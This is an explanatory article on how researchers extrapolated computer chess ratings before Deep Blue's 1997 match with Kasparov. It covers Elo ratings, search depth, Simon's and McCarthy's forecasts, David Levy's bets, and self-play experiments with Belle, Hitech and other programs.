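# Computer chess rating extrapolations before Deep Blue's 1997 match

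## Ratings, search depth and the machines involved

In the late 1970s, computer chess researchers began to measure how much stronger a program became when it searched further ahead or ran on a faster computer. The gain was large and, at first, fairly steady, so some of them extrapolated the trend to estimate when a machine would play as well as the human world champion. Such estimates appeared in conference papers, magazine articles and engineering reports for almost twenty years. They can be checked against the match of May 1997, in which Deep Blue, a special-purpose machine built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 over six games.

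Such a forecast takes little arithmetic, and most of the difficulty is in interpreting the numbers. The forecaster multiplies the rating points a program gains from a given increase in speed by the increase engineers expect, adds the result to the program's current rating, and compares the total with the champion's rating.

### Ratings and expected scores

Chess federations measure playing strength with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers Past and Present*, dates its adoption by the US Chess Federation to 1960 and by the World Chess Federation, known as FIDE, to 1970. A rating is a four-digit number, and only differences between ratings carry any meaning. Suppose one player's rating exceeds another's by d points. With a win counting 1 and a draw one half, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

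expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%, and a 200-point lead raises the stronger player's expected score to 76%. The formula can also be used to convert a score into a rating difference: d = 400 × log10(score / (1 − score)). A score of 75% means three points won for each point lost, and since the logarithm of 3 is 0.477, the difference is about 191 points. A score of 58.3%, or 3.5 points out of six, gives a difference of about 58 points.

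Elo's original table used the normal distribution instead. In that table, an expected score of 75% corresponds to a rating difference of 189 to 197 points, and 58% to a difference of 54 to 61, so the choice of curve hardly matters in this range. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes the US federation's later switch to the formula above.

Rating differences can be added together. Each additional 191 rating points of difference triples the ratio of game points won to game points lost, so a player rated 382 points higher should win nine game points for every one lost, or 90%. Researchers relied on this property whenever they measured the rating gain from one improvement, then from the next, and added the two.

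A performance rating applies the same idea to a single event by adding the rating difference that the score implies to the opponents' average rating. Someone who scores 75% against opponents averaging 2400 performs at about 2591. Elo wanted at least thirty games before trusting such a figure, and the US federation treats a rating from 25 games or fewer as provisional. This caution is reasonable because, if half the games are draws and the opponents are of equal strength, the standard error of a performance rating is about 50 points for 25 games and about 100 for six. In the notable human-computer contests, Regan counts at most a dozen games under standard tournament conditions for any major version of a machine.

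A rating of 2000 marks a strong amateur or "expert", 2200 marks a master, and FIDE requires 2500 for the grandmaster title. Kasparov was the first player to pass 2800 on the FIDE list and peaked at 2851.

### How a program searches

A chess program chooses its move by looking ahead. It generates every legal move in the current position, then every reply, then every answer to each reply. These form a game tree, with positions as nodes and moves as branches. A ply is one move by one side, so an eight-ply search covers four moves by each player. Marsland (1987), in *Searching for Chess*, traces the term to Arthur Samuel's early work on machine learning.

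No computer can follow the tree to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and scores the position there with a formula called an evaluation function. The score depends mostly on material. If a pawn counts 100, a knight or bishop counts 300 to 350, a rook around 500 and a queen 850 to 1,000. Smaller terms cover factors such as pawn structure, mobility and king safety.

The minimax rule carries these scores back up the tree. It takes the highest score among the branches when the program is to move and the lowest when the opponent is to move, on the assumption that the opponent will choose the reply worst for the program. The program should play the move whose score reaches the top.

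Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer as a full search with far less work. Suppose the program has found that its first candidate move keeps the game level. It turns to a second candidate, and the first reply it examines wins a rook for the opponent. The program can drop the second candidate without examining the other replies, because this one already makes the move worse than the first candidate.

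Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, put the typical position at 38 legal moves, so without pruning each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by 38. Alpha-beta pruning reduces this factor to about six. That is close to the theoretical figure for a program that happens to examine the best moves first, which is roughly the square root of the number of legal moves, or 6.2 for 38 moves. At a factor of six, a search of eight plies produces about 1.7 million final positions, compared with more than four trillion at a factor of 38.

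That factor of six, the effective branching factor, determines how many more positions a machine must examine to search one ply deeper. A player who must make forty moves in two hours has an average of three minutes per move. In that time, a machine that examines 100,000 positions per second gets through 18 million, enough to search a little over nine plies. It would need to be several times faster to reach ten.

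A full-width search, often called brute force, considers every legal move down to a fixed depth. Because it stops there, it can misjudge the final position. If the last ply is the capture of a knight, the evaluation function counts the knight as won, even when the opponent can win material back on the next move. Programmers dealt with this by having the program keep searching sequences of captures until the position was quiet.

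Selective extension searches some lines, usually forcing ones, deeper than the rest. The best-known version, the singular extension, adds depth wherever a side has only one good reply. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) reported that with a brute-force depth of 12 plies, the program's longest lines reached about 36 plies on average. Comparing programs by depth is therefore difficult, because two searches both described as 12-ply can be very different.

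### Converting plies into doublings

Some researchers reported the gain from searching one ply deeper, others the gain from doubling the speed. The effective branching factor connects the two. If one more ply multiplies the work by b, then the machine must double its speed log2(b) times to pay for it, and so

gain per ply = gain per doubling × log2(b)

If each extra ply multiplies the search by 5.5, it takes 2.46 doublings of speed, so a gain of 100 points per doubling equals 246 points per ply. If the factor is 6, a ply takes 2.58 doublings. In 1990, Hsu and colleagues gave 200 points per ply as the common finding of the 1970s, which is 77 points per doubling at a factor of 6.

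Authors did not always convert points per ply to points per doubling exactly. In a 1995 paper, Hsu and colleagues equated 200 points per ply with "close to 100" per doubling, but they also stated that a ply takes a sixfold increase in speed, which implies about 77 points per doubling. The difference is small for a single doubling. Over a thousandfold speed-up, or about ten doublings, the estimates are roughly 1,000 and 770 points, a gap larger than the value of a whole ply.

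According to the same paper, Chess 4.5, a program from Northwestern University, played more than a full class (200 rating points) better on a supercomputer than on its usual machine, which was ten times slower. A tenfold increase in speed is 3.3 doublings, so the program gained more than 60 points per doubling.

The conversion between gain per ply and gain per doubling holds only while the branching factor stays the same. Regan notes that later programs, which search unpromising moves less deeply, brought the factor below two. For these programs, an extra ply requires less than one doubling of speed, so the gain per ply would shrink even if each doubling raised the rating as much as before. Gain per doubling is therefore the safer figure to apply across decades.

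### The machines

Nearly all the evidence comes from six programs and machines. The Northwestern series, Chess 4.x, was software that ran on successive generations of mainframes. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories built Belle, which generated its moves in special hardware. Cray Blitz ran on Cray supercomputers. Hitech, from Hans Berliner's group at Carnegie Mellon University, used 64 chips, one for each square of the board. A separate group of graduate students there built Deep Thought, with Feng-hsiung Hsu as its architect. Several of them then joined IBM and worked on Deep Blue.

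| Machine | Period | Search speed, positions per second | Rating (US scale unless marked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess 4.x | 1970s | Varied with the mainframe | Above 2000 in 1979 |
| Belle | Early 1980s | About 8 plies deep in middlegames | 2200 in 1983 |
| Cray Blitz | 1983–1986 | 100,000 | Above 2200 |
| Hitech | 1985–1990 | 120,000 | 2150 in 1985, 2413 in 1990 |
| Deep Thought | 1988–1990 | 750,000 | 2552 in 1990 |
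| Deep Blue | 1997 | About 1 billion planned in 1995 | No official rating; estimate 2850 ± 190 (FIDE scale) |

The billion positions per second in the last row was a design target, and the machine that played Kasparov ran well below it. The 2850 is Regan's estimate, which he made by comparing Deep Blue's moves in the 1997 match with the analysis of a much stronger later program. The margin is 190 points either way, a range that runs from an ordinary strong grandmaster to a player better than any human in history. Regan applied the same method to the earlier machines, with margins at least as wide, and concluded that the ratings people gave them at the time were basically right.

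Hitech's row shows why speed alone cannot account for a rating. *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master*, in *AI Magazine*, reported that the machine passed 2400 in 1988, reaching 2405. In *Aegon Tournament 1990; Hitech best overall*, an online post that began a long quarrel, Berliner (1990) pointed out that Hitech had gained 263 points since 1985 with no increase in hardware speed, and attributed the gain to chess knowledge added to the program. Hsu replied that 2413 was about what one would expect from Hitech's speed. But he conceded that the best commercial programs, which ran on cheap microprocessors, were some 300 points stronger than the university machines would have been at equal speed.

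At 77 rating points per doubling of speed, a 300-point difference equals a fifteenfold increase in speed. Berliner's argument was therefore reasonable, whatever the right explanation for Hitech is. Two programs may gain equally from each doubling and still be rated hundreds of points apart, and drawing a line through the ratings of successive machines means attributing some of the programmers' gains to hardware.

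### Two rating scales

The machines earned their ratings mostly in American tournaments, on the US Chess Federation's scale, while Kasparov's rating came from FIDE. The two systems use the same mathematics, but each adjusts its ratings to results among its own players, and their zero points are not fixed relative to each other. The populations differ too. When Elo wrote, the FIDE list included only players above 2200, most of them close to their peak, while the American list extended down to novices.

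Around 1990, top players' American ratings were between about 70 and 100 points higher than their FIDE ratings. Hsu gave that range in a December message in the AIList Digest (1988), and placed Kasparov at about 2760 on the FIDE scale, or 2830 to 2860 on the American one. In a May 1990 post, Berliner equated a FIDE performance of 2592 with about 2690 on the American scale, a gap of 98 points.

Neither figure is constant. A much later thread on the US federation's forum, *USCF Rating for International Tournaments*, quotes a conversion rule with no gap below 2200 and a gap of only 50 points at 2600. Subtracting a flat 100 points from every American rating would be wrong for weaker players and for other decades.

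A projection should use one rating scale throughout. When Deep Thought's American rating of 2552 is compared with Kasparov's FIDE rating of 2760, the machine appears to be 208 points behind. With both ratings on the American scale, the gap is 278 to 308 points. Mixing the scales therefore understates the gap by 70 to 100 points, about the gain from one doubling of speed, or two years of progress if machines double in speed every two years.

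Projections were not always published with their rating scale. The 1990 article by Hsu and colleagues describes a projected level of 3400 as 500 points above Kasparov's rating record, which puts the record near 2900. That figure fits the American scale and is higher than any FIDE rating Kasparov held.

### Matching the rating and winning the match

A machine that reaches the champion's rating should score 50% against the champion over a long series, but it could still win or lose a particular match. Forecasters often treated reaching the rating and winning a match as the same achievement. The prizes endowed by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin distinguished them more clearly. Belle won $5,000 for a US master's rating, and Deep Thought qualified for $10,000 by performing above 2500 over 25 consecutive games, but the $100,000 prize was for world champion status.

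Chance plays a large part in a six-game match. As a rough model, treat each game as two independent half-points, and let the machine's chance of winning each one equal its expected score per game. Equal players then draw half their games. A machine level with the champion wins the match 39% of the time, loses it 39% of the time and ties the rest. With a lead of 58 rating points, it wins 62% of the time. A plot of 1997 American games on the statistician Mark Glickman's page, *US Chess Ratings*, suggests that closely matched players draw more often as their ratings rise, and more draws would mean more tied matches.

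Ratings describe results against a broad field, but a champion can also spend months studying one opponent. Kasparov told the Deep Thought team that the very best players should be able to exploit a machine's special weaknesses, and the team came to take this seriously. In their 1995 paper, Hsu and colleagues estimated that Kasparov, after studying all of Deep Thought's games, could have played as if rated 200 points higher in their 1989 exhibition match. If that estimate is right, a machine with the same rating as the champion could expect to score only 24% against him when he was fully prepared. In the same rough model, it would win about one six-game match in ninety.

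## Early expert promises and David Levy's bets, 1957 to 1989

Herbert Simon made the best-known early forecast of a computer world champion on 14 November 1957, in a banquet address to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The forecast used neither a rating nor a measured rate of progress. Simon, an economist and political scientist who had turned to artificial intelligence, had prepared the address with Allen Newell, his partner in that work. The journal *Operations Research* printed it in early 1958 as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving*.

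### Simon and Newell's ten years

Simon made four predictions. The first was that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion ...". The others were that a computer would prove an important new theorem, that one would write music that critics took seriously, and that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs.

The proviso covers the case where chess officials refuse to let a machine enter. It makes the prediction a claim about playing strength, which is the only way to test it, since no computer has ever held the title. Even Deep Blue's 1997 match was not for the official championship, as Sullivan (1997) pointed out a few months later in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*. The proviso made no difference when the ten years ran out in 1967, because no program was anywhere near championship strength.

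Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the talk at length, including the reasons for the forecast. Simon and Newell distinguished well-structured problems, which can be solved by a known calculation, from ill-structured ones, for which people use judgment and rules of thumb, or heuristics. They believed they had the elements of a theory of how people solve ill-structured problems, and that a computer could use the same methods. Their main example was a program, written with Cliff Shaw, that discovered proofs in logic by searching selectively among the possible steps. Simon also mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter A from a round figure, a computer that designed small electric motors, one that composed counterpoint and one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers". On chess, he said only that several computers knew "the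 rudiments", and he warned that there were still very few successful heuristic programs.

The forecast that a computer would win the world title therefore rested on a few demonstrations, mostly outside chess, and an impression that research was moving fast. It included no measure of how far existing chess programs were from the champion's level, and their own program was very far from it. In *Herbert A. Simon*, an interview for the magazine *Omni*, Stewart (1994) asked how well the program had played. Simon answered "Not well" and did not dispute that a ten-year-old had beaten it, though he added that the child was bright. Some chess players were scornful of the forecast from the start. One who had read about the program wrote in a remembrance of Simon, reproduced in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, that he laughed at the prediction "because I knew too much about chess".

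### The bet of 1968

Ten years after the talk, the same kind of confidence cost several researchers money. In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion and a programming assistant at Glasgow University, went to a workshop in Edinburgh at the invitation of Donald Michie, who ran the machine intelligence department there. At a party one evening Levy played a friendly game against John McCarthy of Stanford, a founder of artificial intelligence, and won. McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years.

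Levy thought this was nonsense. A few weeks earlier he had easily beaten a program that Alan Kotok had written in the early 1960s. He offered to bet £500, more than half his annual salary of £895, and McCarthy called across to Michie, who asked for half of the bet. *Oral History of David Levy* (Computer History Museum, 2006) records Levy's own account, given 37 years after the event. The shorter version in *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) gives the same stake and names the same people.

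The two sides shook hands and wrote nothing down. Levy would collect if no program had beaten him in a match by the end of August 1978. About a year later, at another of Michie's workshops, Levy met Seymour Papert of MIT, who wanted to bet on five years. Levy told him that five years would be unfair to Papert and accepted a £250 bet on the ten-year terms instead. Ed Kozdrowicki, who had helped to write a program called COKO, bet another £250 around 1971. About 1974 Michie doubled his share to £500, with a side bet that the winning program would be one he had helped to develop. These additions brought the total to £1,250. Some later accounts name Newell among the bettors, but Levy lists only these four.

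McCarthy had promised much less than Simon. Levy's international rating in the 1970s was about 2360, some 400 points below Bobby Fischer's when Fischer gave up competitive chess. A player rated that far below the champion expects to score about 9% against him. Programs still failed to beat Levy within the ten years. For most of that time he played no formal match against a program because "none of them were good enough", as he wrote in a passage quoted in the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. He began in 1977, when Chess 4.5 started to do well against people, and beat it in Pittsburgh that April.

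### The match in Toronto

The deciding match began on 26 August 1978, five days before the deadline, and ran into September. Levy sat in a soundproof glass booth at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto, and his opponent, Chess 4.7, ran on a Control Data mainframe in Minneapolis. He checked each position for tactical tricks a few moves deep, which the program would certainly find, and otherwise made quiet moves whose purpose lay well beyond its search depth.

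He overdid this in the first game and nearly lost, but managed a draw. He won the second and third. In the fourth, he chose an opening he knew to be unsound to see how a sharp tactical fight would go, and lost. He went back to the quiet method for the fifth game and won.

Sources disagree about the score. Some give 4½–1½, which implies six games, but Levy says the sixth was never played because he had already won. Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* records the moves of the five games, whose results add up to 3½–1½.

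Three of the four losers paid Levy. In a February 1979 letter to readers of a computer chess newsletter, reprinted on Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy* page, he wrote that Michie, McCarthy and Papert had paid promptly, but that Kozdrowicki had not paid and would not give a satisfactory answer to his calls and letters. Kozdrowicki still had not paid by 2005. Based on the shares Levy describes, he collected £1,000 of the £1,250.

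The match is weak evidence of the rating of Chess 4.7, then the best program in the world, with estimates ranging from 1850 to 2360 on the American scale. Levy's 70% score implies that he was 147 points stronger, which would put the program at about 2210 on the international scale, or 2360 on the American one by his own conversion of 150 points. In *The intelligent gamer*, a magazine column, Levy (1984) put its strength at around 1850 on the American scale, and in the 2005 interview he accepted a figure of roughly 2000. Against an opponent rated 1850, he would have been expected to lose about a tenth of a point in five games, but he lost one and a half. Part of that was due to the experiment in game four, and the rest could be luck in so short a match.

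### Levy changes his mind

In 1973, halfway through the bet, Levy wrote that he would still win if the period were extended by another ten years. He also wrote that no program was likely to earn the International Master title before 2000, and that a computer champion was something for "the pages of a science fiction book". But in a 1979 interview with *Omni*, after the Toronto match, he was certain that a computer would become a "terrifyingly good world champion". Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* excerpts the interview.

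He dated the start of the change to a tournament in Stockholm in 1974, where an American program sacrificed a piece for a long-term positional advantage just after he had told the audience he did not expect it to. By 1979 his argument was about hardware. He thought computers might be a hundred thousand or a million times faster within a decade, and that they would defeat the best players through sheer computing power. He added that he would have preferred a champion that looked at few moves and judged them intelligently.

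Levy's figure for hardware was far too high. By his account, the top programs of 1979 examined up to two million positions per move. Ten years later Deep Thought examined about 135 million, at 750,000 positions per second and three minutes a move. Levy had allowed for an increase of at least a hundred thousand times, but nearly 70 times as many positions, together with better programming, was enough to beat him.

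No program beat Levy in a match until 1989, and he won another bet before then. Early in 1979, the computer scientist Dan McCracken bet him $1,000 that a program would beat him within five years. They settled the bet in 1984, when Levy played Cray Blitz, which had won the computer world championship the year before. Levy trained with another International Master, Danny Kopec, refined what he called his "do-nothing" strategy, and won 4–0. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where one of the program's developers worked, records that Cray Blitz lost two of those games to hardware failures. Robert Hyatt, who originally wrote the program, did not think it would have won the match without them.

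The two games played are weak evidence of the program's rating, but they show that a prepared master could still make a program rated about 2200 look helpless. They may have influenced opinion at the annual conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in San Francisco that October. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts there could not agree on whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player, which happened thirteen years later.

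The strength of the programs at the same conference helps explain the doubt. Marsland (1984), in *Blitz Blasts Best*, listed Cray Blitz and Belle, the two highest-rated entrants in the tournament held alongside it, at 2200. That was at least 580 points below Fischer, so a champion could expect to score about 97% against them. The gap could reasonably have seemed permanent, but programs had climbed about 600 points in the previous ten years. Levy, who had looked at that rise, argued in his column that November that programs which already beat grandmasters at blitz, where each side has only minutes for the whole game, would sooner or later contend with world champions at normal speed. He dated only one chess milestone, predicting that a program would win a tournament game against a grandmaster by 1994. Deep Thought did so in 1988, against Bent Larsen.

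By then Levy had stopped betting because he could see how fast the programs were improving. He instead offered $1,000 to the first team whose program beat him in a match, and *Omni* added $4,000. Deep Thought played him for the prize in London at the end of 1989. Levy prepared with Kopec again and correctly predicted that he would lose 4–0. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the operator told him afterwards that the team had added 30 new terms to the evaluation function before the match, so even this result did not come from speed alone.

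A computer took twenty-one years to beat Levy in a match, not the ten McCarthy had bet on. Levy's boast that he could survive another decade was right with a year to spare. His remark about the International Master title was wrong by more than ten years as a judgment of strength, since Deep Thought was well above that level by 1988.

### Why the early dates were wrong

Simon and McCarthy both expected the winning program to think somewhat like a person. Simon explained to Stewart that with 20 plausible moves for each side, looking three plies ahead means considering 8,000 positions, and grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred. It therefore seemed sensible to look for the rules people use to choose those hundred. Simon's 1950s program was goal-directed and examined few moves. He said its purpose was to explore how people played chess.

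The approach had one real success, a program called MATER that Simon and George Baylor wrote in the 1960s. It handled only attacks on the king and never examined more than 100 choices, yet it found most of the famous mating combinations in the chess books, some of them eight moves deep. But mating attacks are the easiest positions in which to search selectively, because a check leaves the opponent few legal replies. In a quiet position, a program has to discard moves before calculating where they lead, and one wrong omission can lose the game. Levy called the human ability to judge such positions a kind of sixth sense, and nobody managed to write it down as rules good enough to beat a master.

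Chess programs progressed by searching nearly everything on faster and faster machines. In the letter that came with his cheque, McCarthy told Levy that he did not mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to win the bet and was sorry that all the real progress had come from brute force. The letter explains his error fairly, since he had forecast progress from a different line of research. Faster hardware was not the only cause, and Levy thought programs improved each year mainly because programmers met at annual tournaments and traded ideas.

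Those tournaments also began to provide a record of program strength over time, which the early forecasters had lacked. When Levy made his bet, he knew of only one program that had entered a human tournament, and it had done very badly in a small local event. The ACM's annual computer championship started in 1970 with six entrants, and ChessBase lists benchmarking progress among the championship's original purposes.

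By 1984 Levy could cite three ratings on the American scale: just above 1600 for the best programs in 1974, around 1850 in 1978, and 2203 for Belle in 1983. These imply a gain of 60 to 70 points a year. Given the doubts about the 1978 figure, they are a weak basis for a forecast, but Simon and McCarthy had none. In 1986 Levy fitted a line to a longer series of results.

Simon never accepted that he had been wrong in any important way. When asked by email for a reference for his chess prediction, he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). In the obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, Gobet (2001) reports that Simon felt vindicated in 1997 and liked to say that 30 years instead of 10 was a small error.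 Deep Blue's win in fact came thirty-nine and a half years after the talk, about thirty years late and roughly four times as long as Simon had predicted.

In 1957 most people were still asking whether a machine could ever beat the world chess champion. Simon was right that one could, while the chess player who laughed, Levy in 1973 and part of the 1984 panel were wrong. But the method was not the one Simon had expected, and Gobet writes that he was disappointed to see brute force succeed. In public, Simon disputed that brute force explained the result. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), he and Toshinori Munakata argued that Deep Blue's improvement since its first match with Kasparov a year earlier came mostly from added chess knowledge, because doubling its speed had gained it only a fraction of a ply. That may well be true of that one year.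 But according to the same article, Deep Blue searched about 18 billion positions in three minutes, whereas the program Simon had in mind in 1957 was meant to find its move after looking at very few.

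## Self-play experiments: what one more ply was worth

Forecasters could not tell from a program's tournament record how much of its improvement came from faster hardware, because the programmers were also improving the software. Ken Thompson, one of Belle's two builders, separated the two causes by having Belle play a copy of itself that searched one ply deeper. The match score gave the value of the extra ply in rating points. Thompson published the first results in 1982. Over the next fifteen years other researchers ran similar experiments with their own programs, and those who varied the search depth found gains of 195 to 232 points per ply.

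### How a self-play match measures a ply

In a self-play experiment, two copies of a program play each other with the same evaluation function, search rules and opening library, but one searches a ply deeper. If a copy searching six plies scores 75% against one searching five, it is 191 points stronger under the rating formula. The experimenter then matches seven plies against six and eight against seven, and adds up the differences to plot strength against depth.

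Because the copies differ only in search depth, the result must come from the extra ply or from luck. The programmers add no chess knowledge between matches, and no human opponent prepares for the machine or has a bad day. An experimenter can also give one copy less thinking time or run it at a lower speed, which measures the gain per doubling without assuming a branching factor.

Self-play experiments can easily vary more than search depth. Heinz (2000) pointed out in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* that opening positions, endgame databases and the memory a program uses to store positions it has already searched can all affect the score. If an experimenter gives the deeper copy more memory to finish the games sooner, the score no longer measures the effect of depth alone.

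In theory, a fixed-depth search stops every line at the same ply, but Heinz explained that most experimenters limited only the nominal depth and left the program's usual extensions and shortcuts switched on. Raising the limit by one then lengthens some lines by more than one ply and others by less, so gains per ply may not be quite comparable between programs.

Self-play experiments measure only the rating differences between versions of a program. They can show that an eight-ply Belle is 200 points stronger than a seven-ply Belle, but to compare either with Kasparov, a forecaster must first link the results to a rating earned against people.

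### Thompson's two experiments with Belle

In the first experiment, Belle played five 20-game matches against itself at depths from three to eight plies. The four-ply copy beat the three-ply copy by 16 points to 4, a difference of 241 rating points. The five-ply copy beat the four-ply copy by 14½ to 5½, or 168 rating points. The gain averaged 246 points per ply over all five matches, so the deeper copy must have won the other three by about 16½ to 3½ on average. Thompson saw no sign that the gain was shrinking.

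Ken Thompson and Joe Condon published a larger experiment in 1983. Six copies of their program Belle, searching from four to nine plies, played a 300-game round robin in which each pair met 20 times. The average gain fell to 217 rating points for each extra ply.

Condon and Thompson compared the results with a rule of thumb from Monty Newborn, a McGill University computer scientist, that doubling a program's speed adds 100 points. That is about 250 points per ply at a branching factor of 5.5. The rule held from four to six plies, but beyond that, they wrote, "ratings do not grow as fast as predicted". If the first two extra plies added at least 250 points each, the last three cannot have averaged much more than 195. Condon and Thompson left any major conclusions to the reader.

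In a 2005 interview, Thompson recalled making a rough extrapolation of his own in the early 1980s. He had estimated that a program searching 12 or 13 plies would be comparable to the world champion. He believed that the curve of playing strength against search depth had to flatten somewhere, but Belle was still on the steep part and he could not tell where the flattening would begin.

His estimate already allowed for the gain per ply to shrink considerably. In 1983 Belle searched about eight plies and was rated 2200, about 650 points below the roughly 2850 that Hsu later gave for Kasparov on the American scale. Closing that gap in four or five more plies would require only 130 to 160 points per ply, well under the average gain in either of Thompson's experiments.

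A forecaster working from Belle's games needed to know whether the gain was really shrinking, because the answer could move the crossing date by seven years or more. Suppose machines double in speed every two years. At a constant 100 points per doubling, a machine makes up 650 points in thirteen years, which puts the crossing in 1996. If the gain shrinks and the machine needs four or five more plies, that takes ten to twelve doublings, which puts the crossing between 2003 and 2008.

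### The repeats

The later studies used very different equipment. TechMate, written by Alexander and Barbara Szabo, ran on two Atari ST home computers joined through their music ports. Peter Mysliwietz varied the speed of his parallel program, Zugzwang, by changing the number of processors. Jonathan Schaeffer tested his program Phoenix, and Andreas Junghanns and Yngvi Björnsson contributed The Turk. Hans Berliner's group tested Hitech and a simplified version called Lotech.

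| Program | Published | What varied | Games (per match) | Average gain | Gain per doubling, at a branching factor of 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, first experiment | 1982 | Depth, 3–8 plies | 100 (20) | 246 per ply | 100 |
| Belle, second experiment | 1983 | Depth, 4–9 plies | 300 (20) | 217 per ply | 88 |
| TechMate | 1988 | Thinking time | 6,882 (32 to 1,367) | 156 per doubling | 156 |
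| Hitech | 1990 | Depth, 4–9 plies | 1,056 shared with Lotech (16) | 195 per ply | 79 |
| Lotech | 1990 | Depth, 4–9 plies | As above | 232 per ply | 94 |
| Zugzwang | 1994 | Speed | 450 (50) | 109 per doubling | 109 |
| Phoenix | 1996 | Depth, 3–9 plies | 120 (20) | 228 per ply | 93 |
| The Turk | 1997 | Depth, 3–9 plies | 480 (80) | About 200 per ply | 81 |

Apart from TechMate, the programs gained between 79 and 109 points per doubling, which is close agreement for such different machines. TechMate may have gained more because it was slow and played mostly at short thinking times, where extra search may help most. The Szabos' figures did fall slightly at longer times, but the versions given the most time played too few games to establish whether the benefit shrinks.

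Zugzwang covered the widest range of speeds, nine doublings, or a factor of 512. Its gain per doubling showed no decline, and the nine gains add up to about 980 rating points. In The Turk's results, the deeper copy's winning margin grew with each step from six plies on. In the Belle and Hitech round robins, however, the gain seemed to shrink from about six plies.

### Hitech against Lotech

Berliner's argument that Hitech owed its rise to chess knowledge led him to a second question, whether deep search would make such knowledge redundant, as some researchers thought. A rule about king safety, for instance, helps a program guard against attacks that lie beyond its search depth, but a deep enough search will find those attacks without the rule. If that were generally true, a program with little knowledge should catch up with one that had much more as both searched deeper.

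Lotech was Hitech with most of the knowledge taken out. Its evaluation function kept material, pawn structure and a preference for central squares, but left out king safety and other special features. Berliner, Gordon Goetsch, Murray Campbell and Carl Ebeling made six versions of each program, searching from four to nine plies, and had every version play each of the others 16 times. Robert Hyatt later copied the full table of results into Arsenault's Usenet thread *Suggested chess experiment* (1999).

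| Hitech's depth | Hitech's score out of 16 against Lotech at the same depth | Hitech's score out of 16 against Lotech one ply deeper |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 9½ |
| 6 | 12 | 10½ |
| 7 | 13 | 11 |
| 8 | 13½ | 14 |
| 9 | 13½ | Not played |

At equal depth, Hitech's score against Lotech rose from 75% in the shallow matches to 84% in the deepest. In the matches in the last column, Lotech searched one ply deeper than Hitech. The extra ply was just enough to make up for what Lotech lacked at five plies against four, but by nine against eight Hitech won 14 to 2.

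Sixteen games is a very short match, and it was surely luck that the eight-ply Hitech did better against the nine-ply Lotech than against the eight-ply one. Still, the score rises at every step in the last column, which would be unlikely if knowledge were really losing its value.

A nine-ply Lotech beat a six-ply Hitech 9½ to 6½, although Hyatt considered the two even. It beat a seven-ply Hitech by only 8½ to 7½. Hitech's knowledge was therefore worth about two plies at that depth, or a thirtyfold increase in speed. The comparison is by depth, so it leaves out any time spent computing the extra knowledge.

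This meant that projections based on speed alone would leave out a source of progress that did not seem to be running out. It also complicated the idea that a ply had a single value, since Hitech's and Lotech's average gains differed by 37 points. With so few games per match, though, that difference could be chance.

### How little 20 games can show

Belle scored 14½ points out of 20, or 72.5%. The standard error of a score w over n games is √(w(1 − w)/n), which here is 10 percentage points. The 95% range extends about twice that on either side, from 53% to 92%. In rating points, the estimate for the extra ply is 168, but the range runs from about 20, which is almost nothing, to 430, which is twice what anyone believed.

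The formula Heinz used counts two draws as a win and a loss, so it somewhat overstates the uncertainty. If three games in ten were drawn, the range narrows to 50 to 345 points, which is still far too wide to compare the value of one ply with that of the next.

The averages are more reliable than the individual match results because errors in separate matches partly cancel. In Belle's first experiment the average was 246 points, with a margin of error of about 85 points either way. For The Turk, which played 80-game matches, the margin was about 35. Because several independent averages are near 200, it is unlikely that a ply was worth only 100 points in self-play at these depths.

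Nobody had played matches at ten to thirteen plies, so a forecaster had to estimate the gain from an extra ply there using the trend at shallower depths. The difference between the gains measured in two of The Turk's matches has a margin of error of about 125 points, so a fall from 230 points at the shallow end to 130 at the deep end could easily have gone undetected.

Mysliwietz made this criticism in 1994, and Heinz later worked through all the published studies. In an article he pasted into Arsenault's thread, Heinz accepted that most of the Zugzwang matches, and those of The Turk, were long enough to show which copy was stronger. But he put the 95% range for Zugzwang's gain at 76 to 143 points per doubling. He found that none of the published studies, including these two, could confirm or exclude diminishing returns. By his estimate, an experimenter needs about 500 games per match to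 measure a rating difference of 70 points with confidence, and about 1,000 for one of 40 to 50. Arsenault had guessed that 16 games would be enough when he proposed the experiment, not knowing that others had already done it.

Heinz then ran matches of that length with the commercial program Fritz 6 and published the results three years after Deep Blue's win. The self-play results available before 1997 did not rule out extrapolating ratings along either a straight line or a curve.

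### Why self-play might hide diminishing returns

Most researchers expected each additional ply to add less playing strength than the one before. Self-play experiments showed this in Othello and checkers but not in chess. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) argued that returns diminish in chess too, but that programs made so many mistakes at depths up to nine plies that the effect did not appear in the scores.

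Their explanation is that the match score stays near 80% even though each extra ply improves fewer moves, because the improvements add up over a game. Suppose that searching from four to five plies improves 30% of a program's moves, and searching from eight to nine improves only 15%. Over a game of 90 moves, the deeper copy still finds about 13 better moves, which may be enough to win against an opponent that also errs often.

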